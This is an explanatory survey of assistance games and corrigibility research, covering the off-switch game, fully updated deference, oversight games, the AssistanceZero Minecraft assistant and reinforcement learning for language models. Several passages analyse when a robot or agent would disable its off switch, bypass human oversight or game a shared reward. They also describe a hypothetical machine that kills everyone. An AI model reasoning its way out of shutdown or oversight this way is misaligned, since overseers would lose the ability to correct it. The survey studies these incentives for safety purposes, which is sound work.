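- If they compensate the robot for exactly what it would have expected to earn by continuing, the result depends on trivial details. The robot keeps the switch if avoiding it has a small cost, but avoids it if doing so brings a small gain, such as spare parts from the switch.

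The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence, and Carey's example shows how much the result depends on that assumption. People need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, and a wrong reward function is one such failure. The 10% fault rate is invented, so the example doesn't show how common the problem would be. Even so, Carey reasonably recommends that shutdown depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the robot have no incentive to remove it.

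*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out features that the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant ones. A designer who would rather have too much obedience than too little should therefore include more features. The paper also proposed that the robot test its model against the person's early orders and defer if the model predicts them badly. Carey replied that a faulty robot could pass this test. If its software treated two different actions as one, it would correctly predict that the person would choose the combined action, and might then always carry out the worse of the two.

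### A robot that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, use them to learn about U, and then decide for itself. In the first example, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, waiting yields 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 if the person errs one time in five. A robot that could disable the switch and find out U in some other way would get 6.

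Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this into a general objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out the objection and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell. Yudkowsky argues that a capable machine always has a better option than letting people switch it off, which is to learn everything from them that bears on its goal and then pursue that goal without them. Once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, it stops learning and behaves like a machine with a fixed goal. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself from the start.

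The article illustrates this with a machine that is sure people want paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Its programmers try to switch it off, pointing out that it might get the colour wrong. The machine asks for their favourite colour, is told red, and kills everyone to fill the universe with red paperclips.

Russell replied that this machine is certain of something false, which could happen only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad enough prior, it would converge on what people want, and in the meantime it would act cautiously and ask permission. He added that continuing to observe is an action that people might not allow, for instance if the machine is blocking a railway line. Unless it is certain what they would decide, the off-switch argument gives it a reason to let them decide. He also argued that a slightly wrong goal need not be a disaster.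 If pursuing it gave people 99.9% of the benefit of the right one, they would probably still do far better than they would on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would settle on a goal so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. With a perfect rule, people could safely leave the machine in charge, but they still couldn't switch it off.

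Yudkowsky's argument shows that uncertainty is not a separate safeguard. If the prior or the learning rule is wrong, the robot defers only while it thinks people can still tell it something useful. He asserts, but doesn't show, that every available rule would end in disaster. Russell's reply shows that a robot with the right prior and the right model of people has a reason to respect the switch for as long as it needs them to decide. It doesn't show that anyone can build such a robot, and his 99.9% figure measures the error by its consequences, so it leaves out small errors in a goal that have large consequences.

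The results on inverse reinforcement learning support Yudkowsky's doubts more than Russell's confidence. Even if the robot's prior includes every possible reward, a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead it to infer a badly wrong reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't correct that model. Still, a temporary incentive to defer is useful if people find the errors while it lasts.

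### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that bypassing the switch may be the robot's best choice even when the person is perfectly rational, both players share one payoff, and nobody has made a programming error.

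In the main example, a person wants a robot to delete some files. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code the robot has obtained for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the person knows the version, and only the robot knows the type of code. The table gives the payoff for running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
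|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the person must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, the average of 3 and −5 is negative, so the person switches the robot off. On version 2.0, the average of −1 and 5 is positive, so the person lets the code run. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The team does better if the robot runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The person decides as before, but the team now also gets the payoff of 3 from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the person used to block. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, higher than for any other pair of policies. Full knowledge would raise it only to 2, by avoiding the −1.

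Garber and colleagues proved that the robot can always wait without loss if its observations add nothing to what the person already knows about the state. This extends the original theorem to people who don't know everything. If the person's observations add nothing to the robot's, the robot never needs to wait.

It would be natural to expect that giving the person more information always makes the robot wait more, but this is false. In a second example there are three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B:

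| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version, the robot should always wait. The person then allows the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the person can see the whole version number, the robot should run type A at once and wait only with type B, which the person blocks on version 1.0. This plan avoids only the −5 payoff and averages 4/3, compared with 7/6 for always waiting. The extra information makes a better plan possible, and in this example that plan involves less waiting.

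Communication can have the same effect. If the robot can report everything it has seen, it can always wait without loss. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can turn a robot that always waits into one that hardly ever does. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

The optimal policies give the person the highest possible payoff, but Garber and colleagues say they can still be a concern because the payoff function may not capture everything the person wants. In practice, someone who sees a robot run code without asking also can't easily tell whether it is following the best joint plan or has a fault like the one in Carey's example.

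A designer can instead give deference priority over the payoff. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes five separate utility functions in strict order of importance: deference, keeping the switch available, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. Nayebi proves that this makes the robot corrigible in the partially observable game. However, putting deference first can lower the payoff considerably. In the file example, a robot that always waited would get 1 instead of 1.75, unless it could also tell the person what kind of code it had.

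### Choosing when to ask

Most machines make many decisions, and nobody can check them all. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) therefore extends the off-switch game to a Markov game with many rounds. The AI agent starts with a fixed policy that proposes an action in each state. The agent chooses to act on the proposal or ask first, and at the same time the person chooses to trust the agent or oversee it.

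| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The person may keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the person can intervene only if the agent asks. They chose this rule to isolate the agent's own incentive to defer, so the model doesn't cover cases where the person can force a shutdown.

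Their guarantee requires two conditions on the payoffs. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, which means that a single function Φ of both policies tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one player changes policy alone, that player's expected return changes by exactly as much as Φ does. The two returns then have the form

- agent's return = Φ(both policies) + A(person's policy)
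- person's return = Φ(both policies) + H(agent's policy).

The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that H does not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting in some state. This means that, apart from the effects Φ captures, the person gains nothing from more questions.

Under these conditions, if the agent benefits from switching from asking to acting in some state, the switch can't harm the person. The person's policy hasn't changed, so A hasn't changed, and the agent's gain must come from a rise in Φ. The person's return includes the same rise, and H has not fallen, so the person can't be worse off. Without the second condition, the switch could harm the person. If it raised Φ by 1 but lowered H by 3, perhaps because the person's employer paid a fee for each question, the agent would gain 1 and the person would lose 2.

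The guarantee applies only to autonomy that benefits the agent. An agent that stops asking by mistake can still harm them both.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then trivially true, since anything that raises one's return raises the other's. Safety in practice depends on whether the designer has listed the right actions as unsafe and whether the agent actually pursues that reward. An agent with Carey's sign error would have no reason to ask, and the person in this game could not stop it.

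If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent changes its policy to benefit itself. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, that bound is 40, so the guarantee is weak for patient agents unless the rewards are almost identical.

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a grid. The fixed policy had learned an efficient route, and they then added lava in three places along it. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so corrected the agent with random safe moves. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The two players learned separately, and within 2,500 rounds of training the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero. By the end, they intervened on 28% of steps, down from about half.

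The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI agent uses tools to follow vague instructions, such as placing a trade without knowing the amount. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the person. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated person oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The models learned to coordinate without exchanging messages about their plans. The test didn't include real people, who get tired and may come to trust an agent too much.

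Both players in this game also see the full state. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) drops that assumption, so the person knows more about what they want and the agent knows more about what its actions would do. For example, a coding agent that has read a whole codebase may know of ways a change could fail that its supervisor can't see. To keep the analysis manageable, the model leaves out how actions affect later states.

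## A building assistant in Minecraft

The assistance games described so far are tiny. The stationery robot chose among three actions, and the cooking robot had to distinguish at most six recipes. Until 2025, most published games had about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

Earlier assistance games were small for two reasons. First, the robot has to plan over its beliefs about θ, which means assigning a probability to every possible goal. That is easy with six recipes, but if a goal consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2^100 possible goals, too many for any computer to list. Second, the robot needs a model of how the person chooses in order to interpret the person's actions. Earlier researchers had mostly used planning or reinforcement learning programs as this model, and these can behave quite differently from people.

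In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues took on both problems in a game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

### The building game

A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The world is 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Across all locations and block types, there are over 20,000 possible actions, but most are unavailable at any moment because players can't reach far.

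The reward parameter θ is the finished house, which only the person sees. Both players receive +1 for each block placed or broken that brings the structure a step closer to the finished house, and −1 for each that takes it a step further away. They can't talk, so the assistant has to work out the house from what the person builds.

Some kinds of help need very little knowledge of θ. For example, once the person has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out. Other kinds, such as adding the final decorations, depend on details that the assistant may not learn until late in the game.

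### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a model of the person to imitate recordings of people building, then held it fixed. Fixing the model turned the assistant's problem into a POMDP, as in the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues. They then trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy from the rewards it receives, without predicting what will happen next.

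The assistant learned to do almost nothing. If it assigns a 40% probability to a block belonging somewhere, placing the block has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Early in training it has learned nothing about houses, so nearly every block it places is a mistake, and it first learns to stop placing them. The shared reward also includes the points that the person earns, which the assistant can influence only indirectly. Including these points makes it harder to tell which of the assistant's own actions helped.

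PPO did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for choosing the right block type. But an assistant rewarded this way no longer shares the person's payoff. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it could earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

### Predicting the house and then planning

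Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house separately from learning what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, which can look ahead in Go because it knows the rules and what counts as a win. The building assistant knows the rules too, but it doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks will earn points. A neural network therefore predicts both. It takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

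- a probability for each action the assistant might take, as a first guess at a good policy;
- an estimate of the return from this point on;
- for each cell, a probability for each block type in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

The third output lets the algorithm handle 10^400 possible goals with only 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 cells. Since the reward depends on each block separately, these probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing or breaking any block. They don't reflect the fact that a wall is usually all one material. But the network recalculates them as the game goes on, so when the person places one stone block, the probability of stone can rise along the whole wall.

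The network learns these probabilities from simulated games, in which the training program has access to the true house. The network's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct block, and its average loss is lowest when it assigns exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. The network therefore learns to approximate the belief state without carrying out Bayesian updates.

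To choose an action, the program uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

1. Starting from the present, pick an assistant action that has done well in earlier passes, or one that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the person's next action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the new state from the rules, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
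4. Continue until the search reaches a situation that isn't in the tree yet. Add it, use the network's estimate for the rest of the return, and update the averages for the actions that led there.

During training, the program makes 100 such passes for each move and then favours the actions it tried most often. The network learns to imitate those choices, which gives the next search a better starting point. Each simulated action by the person also changes the predicted house, so the search accounts for what the assistant might learn by waiting, just as the agent in the tiger problem could plan to listen before opening a door.

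The researchers tested each assistant in 1,000 games with houses it hadn't seen in training, using the same imitation model as the person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well in tests without search, when the network chose actions alone, so its advantage over PPO comes from training rather than from extra computation during play. It did need memory, because a version of the network that saw only the current state was no help at all, as one would expect in a POMDP.

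### Which model of the person

The imitation model was one of eight models that the researchers tried. Two were reinforcement learning agents trained to build houses for reward. One of these used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates the noisily rational person of earlier sections. Three were imitation models, trained on 18 recorded games by five people or on half of those games. The last three used a method called *piKL*, which combines an imitation model with tree search to choose actions that are both humanlike and good for the house. The table shows the best version of each type. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted the actions of real people building alone.

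| Model of the person | Prediction error | Completed after 10 minutes | Completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The two reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions very badly. This is probably because the blocks of a house can be placed in a huge number of equally good orders, and the reward alone doesn't indicate which order people prefer. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it finished less of the house than people did.

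The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. In most pairings the assistant still saved the simulated person some work, so it doesn't need an exact model. But how much it saved depended heavily on the model. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best. For the remaining experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model based on all 18 games. Although that is little data for such an important part of the method, the resulting assistant worked with people who weren't in the recordings.

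### Imitation and real people

Developers of language models first train them to predict human text, then fine-tune them on examples of good assistance. The researchers built Minecraft versions of both stages. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the goals. Like autocomplete, it acted when it was confident about what the builder would do next. The fine-tuned assistant then learned to copy an expert human assistant, using the best of 540 combinations of training settings.

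| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Only nine of the recorded games included the expert assistant, so imitation might have done better with more examples. But AssistanceZero learned its model of the person from the same small set of recordings and gained far more from them, because the assistant could practise against that model. The comparison leaves out training on human ratings, the usual next stage for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues thought this would be hard to apply here, since most of an assistant's actions are movements and people can't tell whether a single step left was more helpful than a step up.

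Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two blocks it had placed wrongly, it would often break the other wrong ones itself.

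The participants could see the finished house on their screens as a transparent blueprint, so they knew θ exactly, which people seldom do outside an experiment. The reward also counts only the finished house, so someone who wanted to become a better builder might be worse off with an assistant that did a quarter of the work. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a coach and a learner should have different payoffs for this reason. The learner wants to do well now, with help, while the coach should care about how well the learner would do alone. In their study of 33 people racing simulated drones, 40 minutes with the AI coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% for the better of two rival methods. A designer could keep a common payoff by including the learner's later skill in θ, but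 the model of the person would then have to allow for someone who accepts more help than is good for them.

### How well two learners can do together

AssistanceZero holds the model of the person fixed and looks for the assistant's best response. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied the case where both players learn. In their *online assistance game*, each round has its own θ. The person sees it and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward, which the original definition does not allow, but this matters less because the next round may have a different θ.

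The measure of success is *regret*, the gap between what the players earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of θs. Finding that pair is hard. With ten values of θ, five actions for the person and ten for the assistant, there are 5^10 · 10^5 pairs, or about a trillion.

The first simplification is that only the assistant's policy needs searching. Suppose a hotel guest wants one of six drinks and has two buttons, each of which makes a robot bring a particular tray:

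- tray A has tea, coffee and cocoa;
- tray B has juice, water and milk;
- tray C has coffee, cocoa, juice and water.

Once the robot has settled which tray each button brings, the guest presses the better button. The robot's policy is in effect a menu with one entry per button, and its value to a guest is the value of the best entry. Such menus have diminishing returns, so tray A adds three drinks to an empty menu but only tea to a menu that already has tray C. Mathematicians call a function with this property *submodular*, and they have good approximate methods for maximising one when each button can have only one entry, as here.

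The simplest method adds whichever tray helps most at each step. It takes C first and then A or B, which covers five drinks, although A and B together cover all six. With k buttons, each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best menu. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is less than 1/e, so the method gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. When the reward also depends on which button the guest presses, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach the same fraction by optimising over fractional menus and then rounding to a real one.

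The players also have to coordinate. In the main algorithm, the person works out what a central planner would choose for both players and carries out the person's half. The assistant runs a separate learner for each of the person's actions and uses the rewards to find out which response works. This succeeds because the planner rarely changes its policies and the assistant adapts quickly when it does. Regret after T rounds, measured against 63% of the best pair's total, grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a new policy to the assistant, regret grows only as √T, and halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

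No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve if it may sometimes miss a "yes" but never wrongly reports one, and few theorists believe that it includes all of NP. The proof uses games like the one with the trays. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that it is NP-hard to beat 1 − 1/e on the classic problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible. This limit applies to the worst case, and many games will allow much better results.

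The 63% guarantee applies only when the person follows an algorithm, the rounds are separate, and the sequence of θs is fixed in advance. Real people won't follow an algorithm, and a long project like building a house isn't a series of separate rounds. If an adversary can choose each θ after seeing how the players have behaved, then in some games, even with only two actions for the person, any pair of learners falls short of the best fixed pair by at least a sixth of a point per round. People's tastes aren't adversarial, but they can change in response to what an assistant does, which the guarantee also doesn't cover.

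### When one action reveals the goal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, from the same month, identifies games that are easy to solve exactly. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

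Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and expects the person to act as if alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one could start with either block, so the robot assumes a 50% chance of each. If it sees a side block, it raises the probability of the wide shape only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3,

and puts its own block on top. If the person starts with the top block, the robot adds one at the side. It builds the tall shape either way, and the person has no move that would stop it. This happens whenever the robot starts with a probability below 1/3 for the wide shape, however rational it believes the person to be.

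The problem can be solved with one more round of reasoning, in which the person knows how the robot thinks and that it sometimes makes mistakes. If the robot's choices follow the noisily rational formula with β = 1, someone who wants the tall shape has an expected payoff of 1.76 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side, because a side block leaves the robot less sure what to do. Someone who wants the wide shape does better to start at the side. People with different goals now make different first moves, so a robot that expects such a person can infer from a side block that they want the wide shape, whatever it believed before.

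This solves the whole game, however many steps remain, under three conditions. Each goal must have its own signalling actions, which are never best for any other goal. Signalling must not reduce the reward the players can earn below what they could earn if the robot knew the goal from the start. And the person must always take the best action, however small its advantage. The resulting pair of policies is optimal because no pair can earn more than a team whose robot knows the goal from the start. The computation is also fast, taking time proportional to the number of goals times the person's number of actions times the robot's.

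The third condition matters because if the person also chooses noisily with β = 1, a side block raises the probability of the wide shape to only 31%, and the robot still builds the wrong thing. With β = 5, the probability is 71%. The paperclip game fails the other two conditions, because it has infinitely many values of θ but only three actions, and because teaching sometimes slightly reduces the reward. The Minecraft game fails too, because 20,000 actions are too few to give each of 10^400 houses its own signal.

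### Language models as assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train a language model this way. The actions would be messages, the state would be the conversation so far, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another, which could see θ, would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. It would also gain less from fooling the person, because its reward would depend on whether it had done the task, not on the person's impression of the result.

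Researchers had done little of this by December 2026, and the work that builds most directly on assistance games adds reasoning to existing models without training them. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals that changes during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". The system prompts a language model to propose possible goals and compare them in pairs. On 30 multiple-choice questions, it always picked the right answer when that answer was among the candidates, while simpler prompting managed 56–63%. It had more trouble coming up with the right goal than recognising it. When it had to generate the candidates itself, it got only a third right, no better than the simpler methods.

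*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a *conversational assistance game* and uses the value of information to decide when an assistant should ask a question. The system guesses several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of answering. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more time to think. The users in both tests were language models, so it isn't yet clear how well the system would work with real people.

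Other researchers do train the assistant, using simulated users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withholds parts of a full specification during training so that the assistant has to ask for them, then evaluates the assistant with real users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) rewards the assistant based on ratings of each turn by either the simulated user or an outside judge. Every version trained this way satisfied users more often than the original model. But when the simulated user gives the ratings, the assistant is again rewarded for the impression it makes on that user.

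*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the rival approach, maximising a person's empowerment, to train a coding assistant. In a study, 18 people preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them.

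## Training a language model as a Markov decision process

Developers train language models using a Markov decision process (MDP), the same kind of model that Howard used for Sears. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the computer draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. A transition adds the token to the text, so it involves no chance. The reward is 0 until the model ends its answer, when a scorer grades the whole text, and the discount factor is 1.

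The Markov property holds because the state contains the entire history. But as with the history-based rewards discussed earlier, the agent almost never visits the same state twice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so training has to rely on a neural network.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value of a state is the chance that the model will answer correctly from there. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model has written "340 +". It writes 68 next with probability 0.8, and then reaches the correct answer, 408, with probability 0.95. Otherwise it writes 58, and still reaches 408 with probability 0.1. The value before this choice is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. Writing 68 therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.17, and writing 58 lowers it by 0.68. Researchers call this change in value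 the *advantage* of an action.

### One step or many

A developer can also treat the whole answer as a single action. *CPGD* (2025) notes that researchers use both versions. They have the same expected reward, but the one-step version has no later states to plan for, so the Bellman equation reduces to choosing the answer with the highest reward. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls the one-step version a degenerate MDP and contrasts it with the training of agents that use tools.

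| | Token by token | Whole answer at once | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The prompt | The files, web pages and programs involved |
| What the model sees | Everything | Everything | What its tools have returned |
| Action | One token | A complete answer | Text or a tool call |
| Next state | The text with the token added | None | Uncertain |
| Reward | At the end | Once | At the end, and sometimes for progress |

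A coding agent asked to fix a bug doesn't know which of a thousand files contains it. Opening a file or running a test gives it a signal, as listening does in the tiger problem, so the task is a POMDP. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) writes the policy as a function of the full history of observations and actions, so the agent doesn't calculate a belief state by Bayes' rule. If its network tracks where the bug might be, it learned to do so because that helped in training. The user's goal may also be hidden, and assistance games for language models address that case.

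### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one training run in unusual detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. It gave the model questions with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and asked it to reason before answering. This training produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

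The reward came from fixed rules. A mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, and a program had to pass a set of test cases. The model received a second reward, with the same weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning made sense. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they had no reliable way to check them.

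The update is a *policy gradient* method, which changes the policy directly instead of estimating values first. Write π(y) for the probability of answer y and R(y) for its reward. The expected reward is Σ π(y)R(y). Its slope with respect to the network's parameters is

Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y),

because ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so a computer can estimate it from a sample without listing all 10^5,000 of them. Each sampled answer becomes more likely in proportion to its reward.

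A small sample gives a noisy estimate. Subtracting a constant b from every reward reduces the noise without changing the average, since Σ π(y)·b·∇log π(y) = b∇Σπ(y), and the probabilities always add up to 1, so this slope is zero. A natural choice for b is the value of the prompt, meaning the model's average reward on it. PPO, the algorithm that failed to train a useful Minecraft assistant, estimates values with a second network, usually about as large as the first. DeepSeek avoided this with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples 16 answers to each question and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer i is

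Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring the format reward, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets 3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

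The group's mean includes the answer's own reward, so it isn't strictly a constant. Han and Hu show that this is harmless if the method only subtracts the mean, because the result is 15/16 of the difference between the answer's reward and the mean reward of the other 15 answers. Also dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

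Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model writes 340 + 58 by mistake, then corrects it and reaches the right answer, 408, the update makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. With a network that estimates values, the two could in principle get different advantages, but DeepSeek's researchers argue that such estimates are poor for long answers because the model may later revise what it has written.

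For efficiency, the system generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 updates, so most updates used answers from a slightly older policy. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it limits how much an answer can gain from a high ratio. Without some limit, the ratio could become very large for long answers. If an update makes every token 0.1% more likely, an answer of 10,000 tokens becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

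The run took 10,400 updates and about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often. Training did not reward checking directly, but answers that included it were presumably correct more often. The run cost about $202,000 at $2 per processor-hour, not counting the original text-prediction training.

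R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added training on examples of readable reasoning, a small reward for staying in one language, and learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. AI systems have since moved from competition problems to open research problems, including the one in linear programming described earlier.

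### Learning the reward from comparisons

No rule can determine whether a letter of condolence is good. For tasks like this, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* to their choices. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. Training a language model on this reward is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this learned reward with the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, which the environment fixes.

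The standard assumption is the *Bradley-Terry* formula. If answers 1 and 2 have rewards r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This is Rust's logit with two options, so it treats the judges as noisily rational. As with Zurcher's buses, the model is fitted by finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. But the judges choose between complete histories instead of acting in the MDP themselves.

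*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun et al., 2025) describes this kind of training as inverse reinforcement learning. The paper distinguishes it from the original use of the Bradley-Terry formula, which estimates a separate strength for each item, such as a chess player who has played many games. Most answers in the data appear only once or twice, so a reward model has to predict an answer's score from its text.

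A single reward model can hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and everyone is certain of their preference. The fitted model gives short answers a reward log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than long ones, just as it would if everyone had the same mild preference for short answers. A policy that maximised only this reward would always give short answers, ignoring the 40% who prefer long ones.

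A language model can supply the comparisons instead of people. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had an earlier language model judge each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The inferred reward then represents the judging model's preferences, and represents people's preferences only to the extent that the model judges as they would.

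### Staying near the starting model

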